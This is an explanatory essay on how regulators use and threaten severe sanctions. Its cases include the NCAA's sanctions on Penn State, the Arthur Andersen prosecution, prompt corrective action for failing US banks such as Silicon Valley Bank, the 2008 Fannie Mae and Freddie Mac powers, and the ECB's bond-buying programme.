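The death penalty became an issue again a few months after Daniels published his article. In June 2012 a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Penn State, of 45 counts of child sexual abuse. An investigation commissioned by the university found that its leaders had failed to stop him. In July Penn State signed a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that imposed a $60 million fine, a four-year ban from postseason games, fewer scholarships and the loss of its wins since 1998.

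Accounts differ on whether the NCAA threatened to suspend the team. Its president, Mark Emmert, said board members had vigorously discussed a multi-year suspension. Ed Ray, who chaired the executive committee, denied that anyone had used it as a threat, according to Sports Business Daily's *Death Penalty* (2012). Berst later described something close to a threat. He testified that he had told Penn State's lawyer, Gene Marsh, that if the case went through the normal process, the death penalty would come into play and some people would argue for it.

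The threat was weak. Penn State had no previous major violation, so the rule on repeat violators did not cover it, although one NCAA official argued that a catch-all clause did. Onward State's *Internal Emails Show NCAA Questioned Jurisdiction Over Penn State* (2014) published an email in which the NCAA's head of enforcement, Julie Roe, called the approach to Penn State "a bluff". She later testified that she had doubted whether an investigation would lead to charges. A colleague wrote that they were "banking on the fact that the school is so embarrassed they will do anything", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *E-mails reveal NCAA's attempt to "bluff" Penn State on sanctions* (2014).

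Penn State was well placed to recognise a bluff because Marsh had chaired the infractions committee. Berst testified that Marsh knew the NCAA probably could not prove a case for suspension. The university settled anyway. Even a small chance of SMU's fate may have been enough to frighten its leaders, but they also wanted a quick and certain end to the affair. The NCAA's *Documents clarify Penn State consent decree* (2014) shows that Marsh asked the NCAA to emphasise publicly how strongly its boards felt about the death penalty, to help the university's supporters accept the deal. The threat was useful to the managers it was aimed at because they could present a painful settlement as an escape from something worse.

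The NCAA met fierce opposition even though it had not suspended anyone. A state senator and the state treasurer sued to keep the fine in Pennsylvania, and their case brought the emails to light. The NCAA withdrew many of the penalties after two years and later restored the wins. In *Penn State* (2012), a set of answers to common questions, it had claimed that the sanctions together were far more severe than shutting a programme for a year or two. Penn State won its conference less than five years after the sanctions, which SMU had no chance of doing at the same stage.

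By 2025 the NCAA had also become reluctant to impose a lesser sanction, the postseason ban. Michigan's football staff had run a prohibited scheme to scout opponents, and the college was a repeat violator. According to the NCAA's *Overwhelming evidence shows impermissible scouting scheme in Michigan football program* (2025), this was sufficient grounds for a multiyear ban, but the panel fined Michigan instead because a ban would have punished current players for the acts of coaches who had left. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the financial penalties would probably exceed $20 million. A fine is fairer to the players, but a rich college may find it easier to pay than to miss the games its supporters care about most.

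### The prosecution of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Two Andersen employees told others to shred documents about Enron. In March 2002 the Justice Department announced that it was pursuing the individuals responsible and had also charged the firm itself with obstructing justice.

An auditor depends on its reputation more than any other asset, since investors have no use for accounts approved by a firm they distrust. Clients can also change auditors fairly easily. Merck, Delta Air Lines and Freddie Mac had dropped Andersen before the charge became public, and many more clients left before a jury convicted the firm in June. Andersen, which had employed more than 28,000 people, then gave up auditing public companies. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned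 the conviction because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

Daniels probably goes too far in concluding that the indictment alone caused Andersen's collapse. The first large clients left before they knew of it, and the firm also faced lawsuits from people who had lost money on Enron. But the criminal trial made it hard for Andersen to win clients back, and the market response had ruined the firm three years before the courts finished with the case.

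After Andersen, prosecutors relied much more on *deferred prosecution agreements*. In a typical agreement, they file a charge against a company but put it on hold, often for three years, while the company pays a penalty, admits the facts and reforms its management. If the company keeps to the terms, they drop the charge. Otherwise they can go to trial and use the company's admissions as evidence. Prosecutors had made only a few such agreements before 2002. By the end of the decade they were making dozens a year, including non-prosecution agreements, which involve no charge.

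KPMG, another large accounting firm, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Andersen's collapse had left four firms able to audit the largest companies, and a second collapse would have left three. Andersen's prosecution had therefore made prosecuting another large firm more harmful to the public, as well as more frightening to the firm.

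### Does an indictment usually destroy a firm?

Like Andersen, the investment fund Princeton/Newport Partners closed before the courts had finished with the case. It shut within months of the 1988 indictment of several of its managers for racketeering, although prosecutors had not charged the fund itself. An appeals court later threw out the racketeering convictions. Both firms depended on clients who could leave quickly.

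However, the lawyer Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. Several of the world's largest banks pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014 and 2015 and stayed in business. Even the law firm Milberg Weiss, which depended on its reputation, survived an indictment in 2006, a case Daniels also mentions. It lost many of its lawyers, but it paid $75 million two years later to end the case and continued to practise.

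But prosecutors do not choose their targets at random. If they offer agreements to the companies they expect to collapse and convict the sturdier ones, most convicted companies will survive even if indictment is very dangerous for others. Regulators also helped the banks by waiving some of the penalties that a guilty plea would have triggered automatically. The evidence therefore refutes the claim that a conviction usually destroys a large company, but it doesn't show that prosecutors could safely have indicted KPMG. The risk depends largely on whether customers can leave overnight and whether the company would lose its licence if convicted.

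### Three effects of one use

Using a severe sanction changes later threats because it proves that the regulator is willing to act, reveals how much damage the sanction does, and mobilises opposition from the people it hurt.

Using a sanction once can strengthen or weaken the threat of using it again, because both the target and the regulator learn how much damage it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms expect to lose 100 if sanctioned and see a 20 percent chance of it, so their expected loss is 20. Then one use shows that they would lose 300. If they still see a 20 percent chance, their expected loss triples to 60. But if they conclude that the damage has frightened the regulator, and now see a 5 percent chance, it falls to 15. Because the loss has tripled, the threat weakens only if the perceived chance drops by more than two-thirds. Penn State's settlement fits a large loss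 with a small probability, while the repeat violators fit a probability that has fallen too far to deter them.

Proof of willingness tends to outweigh the other two effects when firms had seriously doubted that the regulator would act, and when the damage stays close to what everyone expected. EPA's early vetoes of wetland permits met the second condition. Each veto blocked one project without closing a company or putting thousands of bystanders out of work, and EPA was able to issue eleven in ten years. It also helps if the sanction mainly hurts the people who broke the rules, since the strongest argument against suspending a team or indicting a firm has been the harm to players and employees who did nothing wrong.

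Proof that a regulator is willing to use a sanction also fades. The NCAA suspended SMU's football team, a major program, in 1987, but in 1988 it spared Kansas's basketball team, the next repeat violator eligible for that penalty. By 2002, colleges had seen the NCAA spare eligible teams twenty times and suspend only one.

Intermediate sanctions let a regulator keep showing that it is willing to punish while doing less damage. Alabama and Penn State recovered from their scholarship cuts and postseason bans, so the NCAA could impose penalties like these without ruining a programme. A regulator can also impose only part of its top sanction. In 2005, the NCAA committee decided on some form of death penalty for Baylor's basketball team after a player's murder exposed wide-ranging violations. It then reduced the penalty and limited the team to conference games for a season.

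Intermediate sanctions also give officials a reason to stop short of the most severe one. Unlike the IRS, the NCAA had a full range of intermediate sanctions, and it stopped at one of them every time a major programme qualified for suspension. Intermediate sanctions make the most severe one more credible only if targets expect continued violations to move them up to the next level.

Deferred prosecution has this weakness too. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement it signed in 2021 after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The department escalated at first, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea terms, and in 2025 the department dropped the charge in return for more payments and promises. Other companies with deferred prosecutions could reasonably conclude that if they break their agreements, they will be able to negotiate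 again.

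## Automatic steps for failing US banks

Boeing could bargain over the consequences of breaking its agreement because prosecutors were free to decide what to do next. American law gives bank regulators much less freedom. A 1991 law requires them to sort banks by *capital*, roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and to take harsher steps as capital falls. This system, called *prompt corrective action*, authorises all the steps in advance, the last of which is closing the bank.

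### Why Congress distrusted discretion

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs a fund, paid for by banks, that repays depositors up to a limit when a bank fails. Insured savers have little reason to avoid a weak bank, so a nearly insolvent one can keep attracting deposits. The owners of such a bank also have a reason to gamble. Suppose it has $5 million of capital left and can make a loan with an even chance of gaining $40 million or losing $60 million. The loan loses $10 million on average. But the owners can lose only their $5 million, so on average they gain $17.5 million and the insurance fund loses $27.5 million.

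A regulator can prevent this by closing the bank early, but closures are unpopular and the bank might recover. Giving it more time is called *forbearance*. Forbearance became very expensive during the 1980s. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), 1,020 savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, failed between 1980 and 1990. They cost their insurance fund about $100 billion and destroyed it. In addition, 1,315 commercial banks closed or needed help from the FDIC.

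GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither raised capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators could choose from many enforcement actions but believed in working informally with banks, much as ASIC later did in Australia. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures. However, regulators had chosen where to be strict, so some of those banks may have been easier to save.

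GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress passed a version in December 1991, but it based the mandatory steps mainly on how much capital a bank held. A companion provision required regulators to set standards for management, pay and loan quality, but gave them more discretion over enforcement.

### The five categories

Regulators measure capital in several ways. The *leverage ratio* divides a bank's core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by its total assets. Risk-based ratios give safe assets, such as government bonds, less weight than risky loans. A bank that misses the threshold for any one ratio drops to a lower category. The table gives the thresholds in force in 2011, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators raised some of them under rules adopted in 2013.

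| Category | Total risk-based capital | Core risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits collected through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | No dividends, a recovery plan, limits on growth |
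| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | At least one severe measure, no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | n/a | n/a | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

The steps vary in how much choice they leave the regulator. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, the ban on dividends applies without a decision by the regulator. For a significantly undercapitalised bank, the regulator must pick at least one measure from a list of ten, which includes dismissing directors and selling subsidiaries. By default, it must make the bank sell new shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can omit one of these measures only if it decides that the measure would not help. An undercapitalised bank that fails to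 produce an acceptable recovery plan, or to carry it out, faces the same treatment.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the lowest capital category, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and winds it up. The regulator can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why the alternative is better, and it must renew that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about a year, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent, is profitable or improving, and meets other tests. For this exception, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also both certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

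The law includes one discretionary trigger that does not depend on capital. If a regulator finds a bank in an unsafe condition or engaging in an unsafe practice, it can treat the bank as though it were about one capital category lower, but it cannot move the bank into the bottom category.

### An imaginary bank on the ladder

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in capital, all of it tangible equity, which excludes intangible assets such as goodwill. It starts losing money on property loans. In this simplified example, its leverage ratio always decides its category.

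| Total losses | Assets | Capital | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000m | $60m | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| $15m | $985m | $45m | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| $25m | $975m | $35m | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| $35m | $965m | $25m | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $42m | $958m | $18m | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

When its losses reach $25 million, the bank must stop paying dividends and normally has 45 days to submit a recovery plan. Any company that controls it must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets, or about $49 million. The bank can return to the 4 percent line by selling about $4.2 million of new shares. If it finds no investors, it can sell $100 million of assets and use the money to repay depositors and other creditors, which leaves the same $35 million of capital supporting a smaller bank.

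After $35 million of losses, the regulator would normally order the bank to sell shares, and would cap its deposit rates so that it could not outbid healthier banks for money for risky bets. After $42 million, the regulator has 90 days to close it. On paper the bank still has $18 million more than it owes, so neither its depositors nor the insurance fund should lose anything, which was the purpose of closing banks at 2 percent rather than zero.

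### Results before and after 2008

GAO considered the system largely untested before 2007. The law had seemed to work for fifteen years, but the economy was growing for most of that time. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007.

FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the law requires, to reduce the chance of triggering compulsory action. A reserve power is meant to have this effect, and it would be the law's greatest benefit, because it would reach thousands of banks whose capital never fell low enough to trigger such action. However, the only evidence for this effect is the officials' statement. Capital would probably have risen in the 1990s anyway, since banks were profitable and new international capital standards took full effect at the end of 1992.

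The financial crisis was a harder test. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. Of these, 270 failed, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 46 merged or wound up at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 recovered. A further 25 banks failed without first being identified as undercapitalised.

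All 270 banks that went through the automatic steps before failing cost the insurance fund money. The fund's median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without going through the steps. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the steps reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. With only 25 banks for comparison, GAO could easily have missed a modest benefit, though even that would be much less than Congress had hoped for.

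A loss of 27.7 percent at the imaginary bank would be about $265 million, although its accounts showed $18 million of capital. Some of that gap comes from the cost of closing the bank and from loans that lose value when their lender fails, but much of it must come from losses the bank had not yet recorded. A bank can carry a doubtful loan at close to its full value until the borrower stops paying, and a bank near a threshold has a reason to delay recording the loss. By the time its reported capital falls, the bank may have been in trouble for a year or more. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A bank normally has 45 days to write its recovery plan and the regulator has another 60 to judge it, so many plans had little time to work.

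Regulators often knew about the trouble earlier. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or became undercapitalised. According to Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the inspectors general who oversee the regulators found that regulators had applied prompt corrective action appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited its effectiveness. So regulators mostly followed the compulsory steps, but those steps began too late. In the earlier period, when regulators could still choose whether to act, they repeated the mistakes of the 1980s.

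The automatic steps did help with closures. Regulators told GAO that state officials, who often face heavy pressure to spare a local bank, could point to a federal law that required them to act. The 90-day limit also gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which the FDIC said led to higher bids.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The automatic steps did not constrain Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) before it failed in March 2023. SVB was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States and served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $56 billion at the end of 2018 to $209 billion four years later. Most of its deposits were far above the insured limit of $250,000, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

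SVB had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they mature. According to GAO, SVB had more than $15 billion of unrecorded losses on such bonds at the end of 2022, equal to 89 percent of its highest-quality capital.

These figures imply capital of about $17 billion, or 8 percent of assets, well above the 5 percent line for the top category. Subtracting the $15 billion of losses would have left about 1 percent, below the line for closure, though tax relief on the losses would have made the drop smaller. The bank's category therefore depended on how its bonds were valued. In Senate testimony, the economist Paul Kupiec judged that SVB was probably insolvent at market prices by early March (Kupiec 2023).

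On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise about $2.25 billion in new capital. Even after that loss, its leverage ratio would have been about 7 percent. Customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

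The supervisors had foreseen parts of the problem. In 2018 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco noted that SVB's funding was concentrated and could be volatile, but it gave SVB the highest possible rating for liquidity, its ability to pay out cash, until June 2022. A review in August 2021 found basic flaws in how SVB planned for a cash shortage. In May 2022 supervisors gave SVB seven more months to fix one of the urgent problems the review had identified. That August they began drafting an informal, unpublished agreement with SVB, but they had not finished it when the bank failed.

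The Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed SVB's managers and directors, but admitted that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Kupiec argued that supervisors already had ample powers under prompt corrective action and related rules. They certainly had other powers, such as ordering a bank to stop an unsafe practice. But prompt corrective action itself would have added little, because downgrading SVB for unsafe practices would have made it only "adequately capitalised". That category mainly adds restrictions on brokered deposits, whereas SVB's trouble came from its own business customers.

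The FDIC was also slow with Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB. In 2019 it told Signature to improve its plans for a cash shortage, but the bank never resolved the matter. The FDIC cut the bank's overall rating from the second-best grade to the worst on 11 March, one day before New York's regulator closed it.

### The search for an earlier trigger

If capital falls too late to give timely warning, Congress could add an earlier trigger. GAO's 2011 report tested several on banks from the crisis. Loans on which borrowers had fallen behind gave the strongest warning. A typical increase in these loans (one standard deviation) raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Lending concentrated in a few sectors raised it to 3.7 percent, and holding more securities, which a bank can sell for cash, lowered it to 2.3 percent. *Fixing prompt corrective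 action* (Kupiec, 2016) also favoured an early-warning measure based on bad loans.

These measures fit the crisis of 2008 better than the failures of 2023. SVB's borrowers were not defaulting in large numbers, and its large holdings of securities would have counted in its favour. GAO's measure of unstable funding covered large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term savings, whereas SVB's clients kept cash there to pay their staff. A trigger based on uninsured deposits, rapid growth and the market value of bonds would have applied to SVB, but those measures are much easier to choose in hindsight.

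Earlier triggers also raise more false alarms. Using data from early 2008, GAO's model gave banks that later failed without first facing any of the automatic steps an average 20 percent chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. That difference is a useful warning, but if the model is accurate, closing every bank with a 20 percent risk would close four that would have survived the year for each one that would have failed. Only stopping such banks from growing would do far less damage to the survivors. Regulators therefore need better evidence to close a bank than to take a mild step like limiting its growth, for which an early and uncertain trigger is suitable.

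GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers besides capital. Regulators considered them but raised the capital thresholds instead. Of 29 experts and officials GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system, but they warned that the effect of any change would depend on how regulators designed it. In March 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank's failure, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers by law.

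### Compulsory steps or judgement?

Supporters of compulsory steps think officials will usually find a reason to wait. Closing a bank does immediate, visible damage, while the cost of delay falls on an insurance fund later. A bank that expects regulators to wait has less reason to raise capital early, when investors would still buy its shares. A compulsory step works like Schelling's tripwire. A common rule also makes it harder for one regulator to be more lenient than another.

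Congress still left the government some choice, through exceptions that matter most for large banks. The 1991 law also required the FDIC to resolve failed banks at the lowest cost to its fund, which normally means leaving uninsured depositors with some of the losses. Another provision lets the government ignore this rule if it would endanger the financial system. On 12 March 2023 the Treasury used that provision to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature. The FDIC initially attributed $19.2 billion of the estimated $22.5 billion cost to covering uninsured deposits, and the law required it to recover that part of the cost from other banks. Officials feared runs elsewhere and may well have been right. But depositors at other large banks could reasonably expect the same rescue. After 2008, some officials had told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get help or extra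 time.

Defenders of judgement point out that a fixed rule based on a bad measurement can make regulators close a bank that would have recovered or leave a bank like SVB alone. Rules can also worsen a recession. If many banks are close to a threshold, each may shrink its lending, as the imaginary bank did, and businesses will find it harder to borrow. An industry group told GAO that the ladder makes banks preserve capital in bad times when they should be using it to absorb losses.

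The risk of panic is a more serious objection. The threat of closure may keep away the investors a weak bank needs, because they could lose everything they put in. Depositors may run if they learn that a bank has dropped a capital category, just as trading halts can hasten selling when investors fear being trapped. The run on SVB followed an announcement that the bank was raising capital, which is the law's preferred first remedy for a significantly undercapitalised bank. Federal Reserve staff concluded at the time that other banks might be unable to raise capital in the usual way without spreading the panic. An order to sell shares could therefore have hastened SVB's failure in March 2023, but it would have had a better chance of success a year earlier, when customers and investors were still confident.

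Some economists would rely on markets instead. Charles Plosser, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that discretionary supervision could not by itself prevent excessive risk and that reform should strengthen market discipline (Plosser 2010, in *Prompt Corrective Action*). SVB's uninsured depositors did eventually discipline the bank, but they ignored its risks for years and then tried to withdraw their money within two days.

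The case for compulsion is therefore strongest for the early, mild steps, which regulators have repeatedly put off and which do limited harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. The 1991 law did almost the reverse, leaving most early action to regulators' judgement and making action compulsory once capital had fallen, when there was often little left to save.

### Early remediation

Congress tried to correct this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 166 required the Federal Reserve to write rules for *early remediation*, another set of escalating steps for large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). The triggers had to include liquidity and other forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2011 but never finalized it.

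In an undated commentary, the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics argued that regulators avoid automatic rules because they do not trust themselves to intervene quickly and sensibly, and prefer extensive regulations that make banks too safe to need intervention. It added that prompt corrective action went unused in every failure since 2008 that its writer had examined as an expert witness. But GAO found that 270 of the 295 banks that failed by September 2010 had entered the prompt corrective action process, so this was not true of failures in general. There is better evidence for the complaint that stern action came too late to help.

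Federal Reserve officials gave a different explanation, telling GAO that other rules achieve much of what the act intended, but they acknowledged that substantive parts had not been implemented, according to RegReport's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). GAO also found that the Federal Reserve had no regulation or enforceable guidelines on corporate governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action against SVB.

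Even if the early remediation rule had been finished, it might not have covered SVB's parent. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which tougher rules automatically applied from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve choose which rules to apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. SVB's parent would have faced early remediation only if the Federal Reserve had decided to include companies of its size.

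### Lighter supervision since 2025

After SVB's failure, regulators first moved towards firmer escalation. In August 2023 the FDIC began requiring examiners to consider escalating any concern that had recurred or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. According to GAO, it also planned to tell examiners to expect to escalate such concerns. The Federal Reserve agreed to write clearer escalation procedures with measurable criteria, but GAO later reported that the Fed had not yet done so.

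Federal Reserve supervision then became lighter. Central Banking's *Have regulators gone soft on enforcement?* reports that the Fed issued nearly 1,000 formal warnings to banks in 2024 and fewer than half as many in 2025. In October 2025 the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also revived "observations", which banks are free to ignore. The share of large banks it rated as well managed rose from 37 percent at the end of 2024 to about two-thirds a year later, and to 81 percent after it changed the rating system in January 2026. Changes in the standards probably explain more of this rapid improvement than changes at the banks.

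The Federal Reserve can cite SVB in support of the change. The bank had 31 formal warnings open when it failed, and a shorter list might have made clear that the problems with its bonds and deposits mattered more than the rest. But supervisors never followed any of those warnings with an enforcement action. Issuing fewer warnings will help only if banks that ignore the remaining ones face tougher action. Non-binding observations add another mild step without making escalation more likely.

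Under the new priorities, supervisors could also miss a failure like SVB's. In 2021 they criticised the bank's stress tests and emergency funding plans. An examiner could easily have classed those problems as procedural while the bank's capital looked strong. The Federal Reserve is also considering higher size thresholds for its stricter rules, which could leave a bank of SVB's size further from being subject to them. The compulsory steps of 1991 remain law, but they still depend mainly on capital.

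## Financial threats that depended on how markets reacted

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money after the bank announced a plan to repair its finances, before any regulator had ordered one. Officials who announce a power over a financial market face a similar risk, because traders react at once and their reaction may determine whether officials have to use the power.

In 2008 the US Treasury obtained authority to put money into two huge mortgage companies. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) offered to buy the bonds of governments in trouble. Both were promises of support rather than threats to punish rule-breaking, but they test whether an unused power can change behaviour, because officials hoped to calm investors with the promise alone and never have to pay. A third case, China's stock-market circuit breaker of 2016, was authorised in advance and required trading to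 halt when prices moved too far.

### Paulson's bazooka

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee or hold them. In 2008 private shareholders owned both firms, but Congress had chartered them, and many investors assumed the government would repay their debts if the firms could not. *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018), an account by four former Treasury officials, reports that the firms owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages in 2006, almost half the country's home loans. The law required them to hold capital of only 2.5 percent of their assets and 0.45 percent of their other guarantees.

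Confidence in the firms fell along with house prices. Their shares lost more than 70 percent of their value in the year to June 2008, and about half of what remained in the first two weeks of July. On 13 July the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for temporary authority to lend to both firms and buy their shares, with no stated limit on the amount. The Treasury could already lend each firm up to $2.25 billion.

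At a hearing on 15 July, senators asked Paulson what this could cost. In the transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them* (2010), he says that a man with a squirt gun in his pocket may have to use it, but if he has a bazooka and people know it, "you may not have to take it out". He predicted that a small facility would certainly be used. If investors can work out when the money will run out, they have a reason to leave before then.

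Paulson refused to name a trigger for the same reason. Senator Richard Shelby suggested several, such as a share price below a dollar or a failure to sell new debt, and Paulson replied that such limits would defeat the purpose. He did accept an expiry date at the end of 2009. He also told the senators that he would buy shares only on terms the firms agreed to, and the law Congress passed on 30 July required the firms' consent. Jester and colleagues call this requirement a serious constraint and attribute it to the firms' influence in Congress.

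Shareholders were not reassured. On the first trading day after the proposal, Fannie's shares rose 20 percent early on but closed down 5 percent, according to a senator at the hearing, and Freddie's closed down 8 percent. Dimsdale (2008) reported in *Bernanke, Paulson defend rescue plan* that Fannie's shares fell 27 percent and Freddie's 26 percent on the day of Paulson's bazooka speech.

The firms' lenders were calmer. Swagel (2009), an economist who worked for Paulson at the Treasury, recalls that both firms could still borrow. But the gap between the interest rates Fannie and the government paid on five-year debt rose from about 0.65 percentage points in early June to 0.94 on 5 September. The promise didn't bring this gap back down, though it may have kept it from widening further, since house prices were still falling.

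Swagel thinks investors mostly believed the government would back the firms' debt but doubted that the firms were solvent. That gave shareholders a reason to sell. Paulson had said that any investment would come on terms that protected taxpayers, so it would probably come at the existing owners' expense. His promise reassured the firms' lenders, but it also gave private investors, whose money the firms needed, a good reason to stay away until they knew the terms.

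Paulson had seen part of the danger. In his memoir, which Jester and colleagues quote, he called asking for the powers a catch-22 because it might confirm how fragile the firms were and scare investors.

The investors' doubts were justified. At the end of July Paulson ordered a review of the firms' finances, and within weeks bank examiners estimated that the two could lose $60 billion to $70 billion together, which suggested that they were already insolvent. On 25 August the Treasury learned that the firms' regulator had just written to tell both that they had enough capital. The examiners persuaded the regulator's staff to change their minds. On 7 September the regulator put both firms into *conservatorship*, in which the government runs a company while it stays in business.

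The Treasury promised up to $100 billion to each firm. In return it received the right to buy 79.9 percent of the common shares and a claim that ranked ahead of existing shareholders. Investors who had sold in July therefore did better than those who had kept their shares. The government put in $191 billion and by 2018 had received more than $285 billion in dividends.

Having the bazooka therefore did not spare Paulson from using it. The power was still valuable because, without the money Congress had authorised, a takeover would have left the firms' lenders unprotected. Jester and colleagues make this point in defence of their own decisions, but it is hard to see how the conservatorship could have worked without that money.

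### A bond-buying programme that bought no bonds

In mid-2012 Italy and Spain were paying much more to borrow than Germany, partly because investors feared that the euro would break up and that they would be repaid in a weaker currency. Such fears can reinforce themselves, because they raise interest rates, which makes a government's debts harder to repay. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the euro. On 2 August he said it might buy government bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms of the bond-buying programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT).

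The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) required strict conditions for any purchase. A country first had to agree a programme with the euro area's rescue funds, and the ECB would seek the involvement of the International Monetary Fund. investingLive's *Draghi* (2012), a list of the terms published that day, shows that the ECB would buy bonds with one to three years left to run, in unlimited amounts. The ECB kept full discretion to stop if a country broke its conditions or the programme had achieved its goals.

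The ECB also agreed to be treated like other bondholders if a country defaulted. When Greece restructured its debt earlier in 2012, the ECB had avoided the losses that private investors took. If it had kept that privilege, each bond it bought would have left the remaining private holders with a larger share of any loss, giving them a reason to sell before the ECB started buying.

No country had asked for help under the programme by August 2014, and the ECB never bought a bond under it, but yields still fell. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so the yield falls as the price rises.

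*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) uses daily yields from January 2007 to February 2013 to separate the effect of the announcements from everything else that moved bond prices. It estimates how much yields changed on each of the three announcement days and the day after, compared with other days. The second day is included because thinly traded bonds may react slowly. The paper also controls for 151 types of economic news, such as growth figures. It measures each as the gap between the published figure and what forecasters had expected, because a figure that everyone had predicted should not move prices.

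The table adds up their daily estimates for each announcement, in percentage points. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Bond | Speech, 26–27 July | Plan, 2–3 August | Terms, 6–7 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2-year | −0.88 | −0.69 | −0.17 | −1.75 |
| Spain, 2-year | −0.99 | −0.88 | −0.21 | −2.09 |
| Germany, 2-year | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Italy, 10-year | −0.43 | +0.13 | −0.39 | −0.69 |
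| Spain, 10-year | −0.51 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.97 |

Two-year yields fell in Italy and Spain but hardly moved in Germany and France, so this was not a general fall in interest rates. The falls were slightly larger without the controls for economic news, and they did not reverse within five trading days.

About half of the fall in two-year yields followed Draghi's speech, before any programme existed. The published terms added only about a tenth, but traders had been expecting them since August, and an event study can measure only the effect of the unexpected part of an announcement. For ten-year bonds, which the ECB was not offering to buy, the terms accounted for more than half of the fall in yields.

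The method controls only for scheduled economic releases, so a political statement on the same day could still distort the estimate. Two of the three economists also worked at the ECB, which had an interest in the result. But another cause is unlikely to have moved Italian and Spanish yields by about two percentage points on those days without also moving German and French two-year yields.

The effect of lower yields on the wider economy is less certain. Altavilla and colleagues fed the estimates into a statistical model of four countries and found that after three years output was 1.5 percent higher in Italy and 2 percent higher in Spain. They estimated about an 80 percent chance that the effect was positive in each country. They assumed that the fall in two-year yields would last the full three years.

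A group of German politicians, academics and citizens also challenged the programme in court, arguing that the ECB was financing governments, which the EU treaties forbid. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court indicated that it agreed and, for the first time, referred a case to the EU's Court of Justice. That court upheld the programme in June 2015. It accepted that announcing a limit on purchases in advance would probably have made the programme less effective, which was Paulson's argument too. The German court accepted the ruling a year later, but said that Germany's central bank could take part only if, among other conditions, purchases were limited from the outset.

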